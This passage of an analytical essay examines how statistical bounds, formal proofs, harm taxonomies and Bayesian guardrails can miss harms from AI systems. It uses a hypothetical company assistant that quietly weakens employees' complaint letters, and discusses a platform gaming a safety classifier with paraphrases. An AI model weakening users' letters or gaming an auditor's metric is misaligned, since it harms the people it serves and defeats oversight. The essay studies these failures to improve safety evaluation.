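The statistical bound, by contrast, remains true after the company adds a 13th category. The company still has 95% confidence that tasks fall under one of the original 12 categories at a rate below 0.1%. The new category defines a larger event, H′, and the higher limit on H′, about 2.5%, does not contradict the limit of 0.1% on H. No new category can refute the old bound, because the list has to be complete only if the bound is read as a limit on all harm.

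This makes the bound more robust than a closed-world conclusion, but also easier to misuse. When somebody adds a fact to a database, the next query automatically returns a different answer, whereas a bound stays the same when somebody discovers a new kind of harm. The company could keep publishing its 0.1% for years after learning about the complaints without stating anything false, as long as it named the 12 categories in small print.

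The two also differ in how much a few mistakes affect them. One missing entry is enough to make a closed-world conclusion about a teacher wrong. A bound applies to a rate, so if reviewers wrongly enter 0 for one task in 100,000, the limit of 0.1% is hardly affected.

### Proofs that allow for more than can happen

Engineers can prove that a system is safe without inferring it from a failure to find a counterexample. They replace the system's possible behaviours with a larger set that is easier to analyse, called a sound over-approximation, and prove that nothing in that set leads to an unsafe state. Since the set contains every behaviour of the modelled system, the modelled system is also safe.

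Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, contains a simple case. A self-driving car follows another car in the same lane. How large must the gap be to rule out a collision if the front car brakes? The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a rate a for its whole response time ρ, and then brakes at b, the weakest braking that the model permits. The front car brakes at B, the hardest that the model allows for. The gap has to be at least

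vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops. Say both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 21 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres and the front car 25, so the gap must be at least 56.5 metres.

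The proof covers every rate of braking up to 8, so the rear car's software doesn't need to predict how hard the front car will brake. Under a closed-world default, the software would instead assume that the front car won't brake whenever it detects no brake light. Over-approximation leads to unnecessary caution. If the front car can in fact brake at no more than 6, a gap of about 48 metres would be enough.

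So the proof uses no default negation, but it is still limited to the terms in its formula, which are speeds, a response time, and rates of acceleration and braking. Suppose the rear car's brakes have worn down and can slow it by only 3 metres per second squared. With a gap of 56.5 metres, it will hit the stationary front car at 11 metres per second, or about 40 km/h. The theorem is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false of this car. The formula also has no term for a mattress falling off a lorry in front.

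Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) make the general point in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a real system has a property if a model of it has that property and the assumptions linking the model to reality hold. In 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, they found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural networks. They left out of their count assumptions that nobody could test, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". Such an assumption would exclude worn brakes, mattresses and all of McCarthy's obstacles, but an engineer could not check it before relying on the proof.

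*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for robots and vehicles that predict the results of their actions. It argues that conclusions about safety should remain conditional on the model's assumptions, and that the system should monitor the critical assumptions while it runs. A car that measured its own braking could detect the worn brakes and leave a larger gap. The paper also lists missing variables and omitted relations as sources of uncertainty, but a monitor cannot test an assumption that nobody has written down.

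Proponents of guaranteed safe AI, an approach they set out in 2024, hope to extend such proofs to AI systems generally. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification serves as the harm predicate. Listing permitted effects is a safer default than listing forbidden ones, because an effect missing from the list then fails instead of passing. Even then, the effect can fail only if the world model has variables that would reflect it.

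Critics have focused on the world model, and point out that existing proofs cover much less than people want from guaranteed safe AI. When engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, they could rule out design errors for every permitted input, but not a defective transistor or trouble in the Martian atmosphere. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to prove, before a machine synthesises a DNA sequence, that the risk of harm from it is below a set limit. Critics reply that this would require an accurate simulation of a virus in a human body, whereas an advanced simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders answer that a checker can compensate for a rough model by rejecting every sequence that isn't clearly safe.

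I find no way for that answer to settle which effects matter.

A specification that mentions only human disease would pass a sequence that destroys wheat, even if the biology were accurate. Better automated theorem provers wouldn't fix this, because the omission is in what people ask them to prove.

### Causes that nobody modelled

McCarthy thought that probabilities could not replace his conjectures. He discussed a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a small boat, and imagined a solver who keeps objecting that there may be a bridge, or that a sea monster may swallow the boat. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of such things, so they usually haven't set up a sample space in which a sea monster could have a probability.

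This is a good objection to probabilities that somebody has to assign to imagined causes, but a much weaker one to observed frequencies. Someone who watches 3,000 crossings and counts the boats that fail to arrive will include those lost to leaks, broken oars and sea monsters, even without having thought of those causes. Statistical bounds have the same advantage. If the company's assistant leaks private data, the leak counts whether it came from a software fault, a malicious email or a mistyped address, provided reviewers can see it in the record.

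Unlike a proof, a statistical bound can cover collisions caused by the worn brakes even if the tester knows nothing about brakes. Suppose the worn brakes cause a collision in one trip in 500, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the sample small. The braking proof excludes these collisions only by assuming that the brakes work. A tester who records 3,000 trips should expect about six collisions, which would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the collision rate, above the true rate of 0.2%.

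A statistical bound can cover causes of harm that a proof's model leaves out, but it requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that collisions happen in fewer than one trip in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trips without a collision, while a proof needs no trips. The sample must also contain the causes that will operate later. If all the test cars were new, none would have worn brakes, and their trips would not be exchangeable with those of an older fleet. A bound can therefore miss a cause only if the sampling condition fails, whereas a proof can miss any cause left out of its model.

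The two methods can support each other. Let A be the event that all the proof's assumptions hold on a trip. If the proof rules out a collision whenever A occurs, then

P(collision) ≤ P(A fails).

A tester can estimate the right-hand side by measuring how often brakes, sensors and response times fall outside their assumed limits. These failures are more common than collisions, so the tester has more data, but the bound will be loose if most of them do no damage. The inequality also requires A to include every assumption that matters. If A does not cover objects that fall from lorries, such objects could cause collisions even when the tester has found no failure of A over any number of trips. A direct count would include those collisions.

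Both methods depend on which effects are counted as harm. RSS is based on responsibility, so if a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked van and a car driven with due caution cannot stop in time, the car has not broken the model's rules. That accident would count towards a bound on all collisions, but not towards a bound on collisions for which the car was to blame. If the car instead passes a cyclist legally but so unexpectedly that the cyclist swerves into a ditch and breaks an arm, there has been no collision. A proof that the car never collides with anything would still hold, and 3,000 such trips would give the same bound on collisions as 3,000 uneventful ones. To count the broken arm, the tester would need a wider definition of harm and a record of what happened to the cyclist after the car had gone.

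## Counting doubtful or unfamiliar cases as harm

When no category applies to a task, the company's reviewers could sometimes count it as harmful instead of entering 0, even without knowing that it hurt anyone. They might do this because the record is unclear or because nobody has seen a task like it before. This raises the limit but also makes it cover some harms that the categories leave out.

### Doubtful cases

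Suppose the reviewers find no harm in 2,910 of the 3,000 tasks but cannot judge the other 90, perhaps because the log omits who received an email. The company could drop those 90, as Lee and colleagues did with "cannot judge" answers in their audit, and compute a limit of about 0.1% from the rest. That limit applies to all tasks only if the doubtful ones are harmful no more often than the clear ones.

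Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, works out what the data imply without an assumption of this kind. The probability of harm splits into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | clear) · P(clear) + P(harm | doubtful) · P(doubtful).

The sample gives an estimate of every term except P(harm | doubtful), which could be anything from 0 to 1. So the probability of harm lies in an interval of width P(doubtful). In the company's sample, the interval runs from 0% to 3%, and the upper end counts every doubtful task as harmful. Adding a Clopper–Pearson margin for sampling error raises the upper end to about 3.6%.

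Sampling more tasks would hardly lower the limit. If reviewers were still unsure about 3% of tasks, a sample of 3 million would give a limit of 3.02%. Better records would lower it much more. If new logs allowed reviewers to clear 80 of the 90 tasks, the limit would fall to about 0.57%, even though the assistant's behaviour had not changed.

The difference between 0.1% and 3.6% illustrates what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. He also points out that data cannot refute the assumption that missing outcomes resemble observed ones, because only the missing outcomes could refute it. However, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) notes that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative, and narrows them by distinguishing types of missing data.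 The company's reviewers could similarly write down why they couldn't tell. A log that a server fault destroyed probably came from an ordinary task, but one that the assistant deleted may not have.

Investigating is safer than assuming. If the company picked 45 of the 90 tasks at random, spoke to the people involved and found no harm, its limit would fall to about 0.5%. (The calculation multiplies a limit on the share of doubtful tasks by a limit on how often they are harmful, adds a limit for the clear tasks, and divides the 5% chance of error equally among the three.)

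Reviewers use this third label only when they have doubts, and in world B they have none about the complaints. The 3.6% limit happens to be above the 2% of tasks in which the assistant weakens complaints in world B, but it would still be 3.6% if the assistant weakened them in 10% of tasks.

### Confirming safety instead of harm

A stricter rule counts a task as harmful unless a reviewer confirms that it was safe. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), an international standard for drug trials, has a similar rule for research on children. A child must actively agree to take part, and researchers may not treat silence as assent.

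If the company's reviewers confirm 2,700 of the 3,000 tasks as safe, the other 300 all count as harm, though most are probably harmless, and the limit is about 11%. To meet a target of 1% under this rule, the assistant would also have to hand at least 9.1% of all tasks to a human, according to Kotte's formula for abstention.

To confirm that a task was safe, reviewers need to know what a safe task looks like. The company therefore has to write a list of conditions. For instance, an email might pass if it went to the right person, contained nothing false and dealt with the subject that the employee had raised. The outcome space is as closed as before, but the closed list is now a list of safe outcomes. Let S be the set of outcomes that reviewers would confirm. Then

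P(D) ≤ P(not S) + P(D and S).

The labels limit the first term but provide no information about the second, the probability that a harmful task passes the safety check. The two-worlds proof applies unchanged to that probability.

Still, people writing the list have less to get right under the reversed default. A list of safe outcomes can have gaps, unlike a list of harms, but each condition on it must guarantee safety. The company can check the conditions it has written, whereas it can't check harm categories that nobody has thought of. Gaps are also easy to notice. If no condition fits emails in Welsh, reviewers will leave every Welsh email unconfirmed, and somebody will soon ask why harmless emails count as harm. Nothing similar would alert the company to a condition that is too generous.

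The email conditions above are too loose. A weakened complaint goes to the right person, contains nothing false and deals with the right subject, so all 60 weakened complaints in world B could be among the 2,700 confirmed tasks. If the company also required the letter to be as forceful as the employee wanted, these complaints would count as harm. But even a forceful letter can do damage that reviewers cannot see, for example if the manager punishes the employee for sending it.

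### Recording everything that goes wrong

Clinical trials separate noticing a harm from classifying it. ICH defines an adverse event as "any unfavourable medical occurrence" in a participant who has received the product, whether or not the product caused it. An earlier version, which TRREE's *Adverse Event (AE)* quotes, gave abnormal laboratory findings and symptoms as examples. An investigator can therefore record an event that has no category yet.

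*Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes how a symptom in a trial comes to be classified. A participant may or may not mention the symptom, and the investigator decides whether to write it down. A coder working for the trial's sponsor then matches the description to a term in a dictionary, usually MedDRA. At the time, MedDRA had more than 18,000 main terms and gained new ones twice a year, but companies could only suggest additions.

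Vaccine trials combine this open category with a fixed list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects sponsors to report "solicited" events, which are chosen in advance and collected over a prespecified period, along with unsolicited events, events that led to medical attention, and deaths. Participants typically record solicited events, such as fever or a sore arm, in a diary. An unsolicited event can later join the list. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Nobody had expected it, but people often reported it after Covid vaccination. When further study showed that mRNA vaccines can cause it, investigators added it to the solicited events for later trials.

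Changes to the menstrual cycle are adverse events, just as myocarditis is, yet the early Covid vaccine trials did little to find them. Researchers asked participants few questions about reproductive health apart from pregnancy, according to NPR (2021). Reports came from the public after the trials. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study* recounts that by April 2022, more than 11,000 people had reported a menstrual problem to the US system for vaccine side effects, and Britain's system had received over 50,000 such reports. Research has since found minor changes in cycle length and bleeding that went away within one or two cycles, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines and Menstruation*, a summary from NICHD, part of the US National Institutes of Health.

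The trials defined harm broadly enough, so the failure was in collecting reports. The window for recording unsolicited events may also be short. Absolutely Maybe, a blog on medical evidence, gives a month after vaccination as an example, and a late menstrual period could easily fall outside that.

An open question can miss a great many harms. Many antidepressants cause sexual problems, and *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine* compares how often patients mentioned them without being asked. The share was 14% in a 1997 study, 20% in 2001 and 44% in 2019. The increase probably has more to do with patients' and doctors' awareness than with the drugs.

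The company could copy the trials by inviting employees to report anything that went wrong after a task. In world B, the sample contains 60 weakened complaints. If 14% of the employees concerned reported a problem, the company would receive about eight reports and compute a limit of 0.48%. If 44% did, it would receive about 26 and compute 1.2%. Both are valid limits on the rate of reported harm and better than 0.1%, but they are below the true rate of 2%. To get a limit above 2%, the company would need to ask every employee directly about the outcome of the complaint, and it would have to suspect the problem already to ask that.

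Catch-all reporting also counts events that the assistant did not cause. If something went wrong after 5% of tasks for unrelated reasons, such as a colleague's illness, the 150 reports would give a limit of 5.7%. Trials address this with an untreated control group, which shows how common an event is anyway, as Scientific American explains in connection with menstrual changes. The company could likewise give a random selection of tasks to human staff and compare the rates of trouble. The difference would show how much harm the assistant adds, though with a wider margin of error than either rate has.

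Coding can hide a recorded harm. In the one study that Schroll and colleagues found on the subject, two coders chose different terms for 12% of 260 events. They also describe a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, whose original report called the drug "generally well tolerated". The paroxetine group had an unusual number of cases of "emotional lability", a term that coders had used only for patients with suicidal tendencies.

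The descriptions written before coding allowed researchers to correct this. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that a later team obtained the original case forms for about a third of the trial's 275 participants and reclassified some of the events as suicidality. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* cites a similar finding for nine trials of another antidepressant, duloxetine, where the coded tables and the written narratives gave different numbers of suicide-related events. The choice of coding would change a bound on suicidality but not a bound on "any adverse event", which includes these events under either coding.

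Even the widest definition in a trial covers only medical events in participants. If a drug made a patient so drowsy that he crashed into another car, an injury to the other driver would not be an adverse event of the trial. The company's version would likewise miss harm to the people who received the emails unless it also asked them.

### Unfamiliar cases

Statisticians can also flag a case because it is unusual, without any judgement about harm. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, test whether new cases come from the same distribution as a reference sample. Suppose a program gives each of the company's tasks a score that is higher the stranger the task looks. The conformal p-value of a new task is

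p = (1 + number of calibration tasks that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

*ConfHit* (2026) gives the same formula for scores that run in the opposite direction. If the n + 1 tasks are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new task therefore scores above all n calibration tasks with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.033% for 3,000 tasks, and reviewers don't have to label anything to get this bound.

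As with conformal risk control, this probability is an average over the samples the company might have drawn. For the sample it did draw, the zero-failure formula again gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of future tasks will score above the highest of the 3,000. Bates and colleagues develop p-values with this kind of guarantee, which holds for the particular calibration data.

The company could count every task above that maximum as harmful. But both figures limit how often ordinary tasks set off the alarm, and they hold for any score, even a random number. They don't limit how many harmful tasks the alarm misses.

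This kind of alarm is mainly useful for noticing change. If nothing has changed, the company should expect about three alarms in the next 10,000 tasks. Many more would suggest that the new tasks differ from the old ones, perhaps because somebody has connected the assistant to the building's door locks. But Bates and colleagues emphasise that the alarms are not independent, because every new task is compared with the same calibration sample. If the highest score in that sample happens to be low, many new tasks will exceed it. The chance of 12 or more alarms without any change is about 4%, compared with about 0.02% if the alarms were independent.

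A harm that was already common when the company drew its sample does not look like a change. In world B, 2% of tasks produce a weakened complaint. Alarms occur on at most one task in 3,001, so even if every alarm were for a weakened complaint, each new weakened complaint would have at most a 1-in-60 chance of setting off an alarm. This limit holds for any score, even one designed to detect weakened complaints. If the company lowered the threshold to flag the strangest 5% of tasks, it could catch all the weakened complaints, but only if the score ranked them in that 5%, and a weakened complaint is a polite letter with nothing strange about it.

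Someone also has to choose the score. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) requires, roughly, that the score not depend on the order of the calibration and test cases. Many scores that have nothing to do with harm meet this condition, such as one based on length, which would flag the longest email.

Good–Turing estimation requires dividing cases into types instead of scoring them. Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. McAllester and Schapire write in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that operators were supposed to pick a three-letter sequence at random from a book, but tended to pick ones that others had used before, such as the entry at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely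 the next sequence was to be one he had already seen.

The remaining probability, that the next task belongs to a type not yet in the sample, is the missing mass, M₀. The Good–Turing estimate of it, G₀, is the share of tasks in the sample whose type occurs exactly once. These are the tasks whose type would be new to someone who had seen only the others, so G₀ is the rate at which tasks in the sample would be new in this sense. On average, G₀ exceeds M₀ by no more than 1/n, where n is the number of tasks in the sample.

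Suppose the company sorts its tasks by the software involved and the kind of request, and 45 types occur exactly once in 3,000 tasks. Then G₀ is 1.5%. For an upper limit, McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any distribution,

M₀ ≤ G₀ + (2√2 + √3) · √( ln(3/δ) / n ).

At 95% confidence, the second term is 16.8 percentage points, so the company's limit on the probability of an unseen type is 18.3%. Under this formula, the company would need about 850,000 tasks to reduce that term to one percentage point.

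Better mathematics can improve estimates of a small missing mass only up to a point. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator keeps the ratio of estimated to true missing mass close to 1 for all distributions, however large the sample. An analyst may therefore know that the missing mass is below 1% but have no reliable way to tell whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%.

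The result also depends on how finely the company divides its tasks, although the division doesn't change the assistant or the harm it does. With only three types (emails, files and bookings), each would occur many times and G₀ would be zero. If each different wording counted as its own type, nearly all types would occur once and G₀ would be close to 100%.

If the company counts every unseen type as harm, the probability of harm in the wide sense splits further:

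P(D) ≤ P(H) + M₀ + P(D and not H, in a type already seen).

In world B the last term is 2%, because reviewers have seen the type "draft a complaint" 60 times. The company could instead make "weakened complaint" a separate type, but that type would also be familiar. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies Good–Turing estimation only to "interesting" items. With that approach, the company could estimate the probability of unseen kinds of harm rather than unseen kinds of task, but it would need a harm predicate to decide which items are interesting.

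### An allowance for wrong labels

The last remedy leaves the harm event unchanged and adds a number to the bound for harms that the labels miss. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, do this for audits of platforms that recommend content to children. They study a platform that tries to improve its safety score without reducing the amount of harmful content it shows, for example by replacing a hateful post with a paraphrase that the auditor's classifier rates as less harmful.

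In their remedy, the auditor first publishes groups of items that mean the same thing, such as four sentences that express hatred of women in different words. Each item then gets the highest classifier score in its group, so the platform gains nothing by replacing an item with another from its group. Let M be the average of these scores over everything the platform shows, and let α̂ be the lowest score of any group that the auditor has labelled harmful. Every item in a harmful group scores at least α̂, so the share of harmful items is at most M/α̂, provided that the labels are right.

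Burnat and Davidson tested the remedy on 500 randomly generated, correctly labelled catalogues, with a maximum permitted score of 0.20. When the auditor scored each item separately, a platform maximizing its profit showed only harmful items. With group scores, an average of 11.6% of the items it showed were harmful. These catalogues are artificial, and every harmful group in them included a version that the classifier scored too low for harm and that was slightly more profitable for the platform.

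To allow for wrong labels, they add a term Δ, the share of what the platform shows that consists of items whose true harm differs from their group's label. An item can be harmful only if its label is "harmful" or its label is wrong, so

true harmful share ≤ M/α̂ + Δ.

In the worked example, M is 0.20, α̂ is 0.90 and Δ is at most 0.18. The limit is 40.2%, compared with 22.2% if the labels were perfect. Δ is a little larger than necessary because it also includes harmless items labeled "harmful", but this can't make the limit too low.

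Burnat and Davidson require a limit on the labelling error for each item, because an auditor cannot estimate Δ from the average error rate. If a single harmful item is labelled "harmless", the platform can show only that item, and Δ becomes 1. A developer who trained the company's assistant to do well on the reviewers' labels could unintentionally push it towards mislabelled tasks, even if the assistant is not deceptive.

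They propose that at least three people judge each item, and calculate that a group of 20 items would take about an hour. They have not yet tried this on a real audit, and three judgements are far too few for the error limit in their example. If all three agree with the label, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the chance that a judgement would differ. To get below 18%, 16 people would have to agree with the label on every item.

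The proposed judges use the same definition of harm as the audit. Like the company's second labeller, they cannot find a harm that the definition omits, so their estimate of Δ leaves it out. The inequality makes no assumption about what counts as true harm, so it would also hold for harm in the wide sense. But an estimate of Δ that covers unnamed harms has to come from people who are free to disagree with the definition.

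The company could likewise publish its limit of 0.1% with an allowance of 0.5% for unnamed harm, and readers would at least see that the 12 categories might be incomplete. But if it chose the 0.5% without evidence, it would publish the same total of 0.6% in both worlds, and the true rate in world B is more than three times that.

The specialists' re-reading of 300 tasks could provide the evidence. If they found nothing wrong, the company could add their limit to its own, allowing each limit half of the 5% chance of error, and get a total of about 1.3%. If they found six weakened complaints in world B and recognised all of them as harmful, the total would be about 4.4%, which is above the true rate. If the specialists also thought those letters were fine, the total would again be about 1.3%.

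## Whether harm can be fully listed, specified or learned

The specialists who re-read the company's tasks find only the harms they recognise. A complete definition of harm would solve this problem, because H would then contain everything in D. Some researchers have tried to write a complete list of harms, and one claims to have proved that no specification can be complete. Others want an AI system to learn about harm from data, or to interpret a definition written in ordinary language.

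### Listing harms

Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list every harm of advanced AI, but they still want to make the list longer. They worry about the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Their model for avoiding it is a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind, so insurers could work out which policies would pay.

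In the procedure they propose, an agency writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe involving AI. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often it would happen, λ, and the average loss if it did, ξ. The agency adds λ × ξ to the expected loss from kinds of catastrophe that have already occurred, publishes the result and writes another scenario. Each round moves one event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. Because the underwriters don't write the scenarios, they are free to give a frightening but implausible story a low probability.

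Suppose a writer at the company imagines a case where the assistant weakens a complaint about faulty equipment and somebody gets hurt. The underwriters expect this to happen once every two years at an average cost of $200,000, which adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past incidents might have, say, a 20% chance of thinking of the same case unprompted. On average, this analyst would count $20,000 of the $100,000.

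Carpenter and colleagues call the missing $80,000 a bias, but they measure it against their own procedure's estimate, not the true loss. If the underwriters' figure is far too high, the analyst who never thought of the scenario may be closer to the true loss. The model allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such an estimate can't be checked against reality until the catastrophe happens.

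An underwriter's judgement is useful mainly for catastrophes too rare to appear in any sample. For a common harm such as a weakened complaint, the company can relabel stored tasks instead.

The estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds there are. Each round removes one of these events, but the analyst doesn't know how many there were at the start, and new technology may add more. Carpenter and colleagues warn that someone who has worked through many scenarios may underestimate the remaining risk. Writers who run out of new ideas may only have reached the limits of their imagination.

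Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, are more optimistic about listing harms. They sort 66 kinds of harm into 11 categories, six for harm to individual people and five for harm to things such as ecosystems, infrastructure and institutions. Users can add new harms at the lower levels, but the 11 categories are meant to stay largely fixed. The design's stated aims include "normative completeness".

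Khan and Prithula report that the taxonomy covers every harm in more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, and they also tried it on the harms in 16 works of science fiction. Both checks are sensible, but neither can reveal a gap for harms that nobody has thought of, because the incidents contain harms that somebody recognised and reported, and the fiction contains harms that somebody imagined. In a third test, they removed each category in turn and found that the others could no longer express all the harms. This is evidence that no category is redundant, but not that the taxonomy is complete.

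The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because one mostly lists effects and the other lists causes. "Bodily Harm and Injury" is one of the 66 kinds, and it covers injuries from any cause, so an evaluator who wants to count injuries needs only that category. An underwriter estimating the probability of an attack that has never happened also needs to know how it might happen, and there are far more ways to cause an injury than kinds of injury.

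A long list of effects can also prompt people to look for harms they would otherwise miss. Khan and Prithula give the example of a university that uses AI to grade essays and checks the AI for bias, security and data quality. Going through their list would also bring up problems such as students' stress over unexplained marks and loss of trust in the university's qualifications. The list also includes loss of individual control, agency and choice, which might lead a reviewer at the company to ask whether employees got the letters they wanted. Without an answer from the employees, though, the reviewer could still enter 0 for all 66 kinds.

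### A claimed proof that no specification is complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that every specification of harm must fall short, whether it consists of rules, learned preferences or large amounts of data. The theorem compares two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of a case, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let V be the verdict that the specification gives. The entropy of O measures how uncertain someone is about O before seeing the verdict. If a share p of cases is harmful, it is

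Ent(O) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The mutual information, Info(O; V), is the average amount by which learning V reduces this uncertainty. In world B, p is 2% and the entropy is 0.141 bits. The company's 12 categories give every task a 0, so the verdicts provide no information about harm. A 13th category that caught half of the weakened complaints, with no false alarms, would provide 0.061 bits, or 43% of the entropy.

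Young's theorem is that the total is always out of reach when harm is defined outside the specification:

Info(O; V) < Ent(O).

In the proof, O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. If the mutual information equalled the entropy, the specification would fully determine O, which would contradict that premise. The mutual information must therefore be strictly less than the entropy.

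The first step is wrong, because a specification can match something defined elsewhere. Suppose the employees, who have never seen the company's rules, decide whether a complaint letter is weaker than they wanted. Suppose also that every weakened letter happens to lack a deadline for repairs, while every satisfactory one includes a deadline. A rule that flags complaint letters without a deadline then agrees with the employees every time. The employees' judgement is still external to the rule, but the rule's verdicts provide all 0.141 bits.

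If "external" meant that the specification lacks some of the information, the theorem would be true by definition, but someone would still have to show that harm is external in this sense. The inequality holds when, with positive probability, a harmful case and a harmless one receive the same verdict. Whether that can happen depends on the specification and the cases it is applied to, so there is no general proof that it must.

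World A is a simpler counterexample. Nothing in it is harmful, so the entropy is zero, and the theorem would require negative mutual information, which is impossible.

Young also proposes the ratio Info(O; V) / Ent(O) as a measure of safety, with a higher ratio meaning a better aligned system. Suppose a specification labels every harmful task harmless and every harmless task harmful. A company that released only the tasks labeled harmless would then release only harmful ones. The ratio would still be 1, its highest possible value, because anyone who knew the labels were reversed could recover every correct label, so the mutual information equals the entropy.

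Young suggests estimating the entropy from how much people disagree about labels, but entropy and disagreement are different quantities. If everyone agrees that 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful and the other 500 are not, disagreement is zero, but the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no classification.

In a short later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) restates the theorem with the added condition that the entropy is above zero. This excludes world A but not the rule about deadlines. Young calls the inequality a direct consequence of externality and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If reviewers see only the record of a task, their labels can contain as much information about harm as the record does, but no more. The data processing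 inequality therefore gives "at most" where Young needs "less than". The paper offers no other proof, so it does not fix the flaw.

The data processing inequality supports the more modest conclusion that no rule for labelling records can recover facts the company never stored. But the company can store more facts, so this limit on specifications is not permanent.

Young's other argument, about ambiguity, is better. In medicine, people disagree about whether treatment that prolongs life but makes it miserable is harmful. If two groups of well-informed people classify the same case differently, no single verdict can match both. However, this shows only that "harm" has more than one meaning, and a specification might still capture any one of them. Young concedes that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

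None of this means that a complete specification of harm exists, and it seems unlikely that anyone will write one. The two-worlds proof holds whether or not one exists. It shows that we can't tell from labels whether a specification is complete, whereas Young tries to show that no specification ever is.

The later paper also proposes physical limits on an AI system's speed, force and reach, which would work like a circuit breaker whatever the software did. A cap on the force of a robot's arm could prevent injuries that no designer had foreseen, but it would do little to prevent harm from something the system wrote, such as a badly written letter.

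### Learning about harm from data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to avoid relying on a written definition of harm. Their guardrail estimates the probability of harm before an AI agent takes an action, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Harm is a binary variable. They state that developers don't need to write down a safety constraint, but do need a process that generates data with information about harm. They leave building this process to future work.

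Whatever produces the data therefore now defines the harm predicate. In one version, someone or something records whether each past action did harm. In another, the data contain no such records, and a language model with knowledge of human preferences might judge an action's predicted result. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that people have specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the system is uncertain how to interpret the specification.

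The guardrail considers many theories about the world. Each starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The result is its posterior weight. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the largest product. In this invented example, it picks the second:

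| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Second | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The guardrail treats the action as having a 10% chance of harm, although the weighted average over all three theories is only 4.7%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from one fixed distribution, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability. Let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and harm probability, and let w and h be those of the theory the guardrail picks. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, so w*h* ≤ wh. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so w ≤ w*. These two inequalities give h* ≤ h. If the third theory in the table is true, the guardrail underestimates a 30% risk as 10%, because that theory's weight is still too low for the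 proof to apply. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

A second result drops the assumption that the data are independent. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among these. With α at 10%, it excludes the third theory, whose share is 5%, and again estimates 10%. With α at 4%, it keeps all three and estimates 30%.

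The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's weight has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than this minimum, the guardrail never drops the true theory, so the guardrail's estimate is never too low.

Both results require the true theory to have a positive prior weight, so neither is distribution-free. A conformal bound holds for every distribution that satisfies the sampling condition, while these results hold only if one of the theories on the guardrail's list is true. If none is, the weight can concentrate on the theories that best predict the data overall, and these may be wrong about harm. The advantage of the guardrail is that it gives a limit on the risk of a particular action in a particular situation. The company's 0.1% is an average over all tasks, so it is not a limit on the risk of the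 next email.

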